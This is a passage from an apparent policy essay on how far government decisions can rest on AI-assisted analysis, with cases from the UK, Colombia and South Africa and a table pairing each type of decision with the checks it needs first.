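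The prompts and answers can also leave a record, but outsiders seldom see it. The British government released seven of the prompts that its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had given to ChatGPT, then rejected requests for broader lists as "vexatious". Tools can also disappear quickly, as with Redbox, which was already closing by October 2025, after free commercial chatbots had become available to many departments. An analysis is repeatable only if the ministry keeps the prompts and output and can still use the same version of the model.

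Rerunning a question exposes answers that change when they shouldn't, but not an error that appears every time. When the models in the Colombian test failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Asking such a question a hundred times, or asking fifteen models, would mainly make the official more confident in the mistake. To find the error, the official needs evidence from outside the models, such as a statute, a measurement or an event.

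### What can rest on it now

How much checking a decision needs depends on how serious an error would be and whether officials could reverse it. Each row of the table also requires the checks in the rows above it.

| Decision | Can it rest on AI-assisted analysis? | Check to make first |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks or documents to study | Yes | Open the sources behind each claim that matters |
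| Drafting a consultation, or asking companies for data | Yes | Repeat the question with names and framing changed |
| Imposing a temporary precaution | Yes, if it expires unless officials renew it | Include questions with known answers, and have a specialist who did not produce the analysis review it |
| Setting a legal threshold, approving a release or declaring a risk low | Only as one source among several | Obtain evidence that comes from neither the model nor its developer |

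A wrong answer in the first row wastes a week of a researcher's time, while one in the last row can stay in force for years, and the companies it favours will have a reason to defend it. Declaring a risk low belongs in the last row because people usually stop looking for evidence after that, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the harm occurs.

The hardest case is an emergency in which AI-assisted analysis is the only kind available. Refusing to use it would also be a decision, as it was with the first epidemic models. Officials can act on it if they choose a measure they can undo, write down what they have not checked, and set a date for checking it. An expiry date matters more than a second AI opinion because somebody then has to review the evidence once more is available.

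The checks also differ greatly in how much work they take. Outside reviewers may need months inside a company, while a set of questions with known answers takes a few days to write and little effort to rerun. Looking up 20 references takes an afternoon, and doing so in South Africa would very probably have stopped the draft before it reached the Cabinet.
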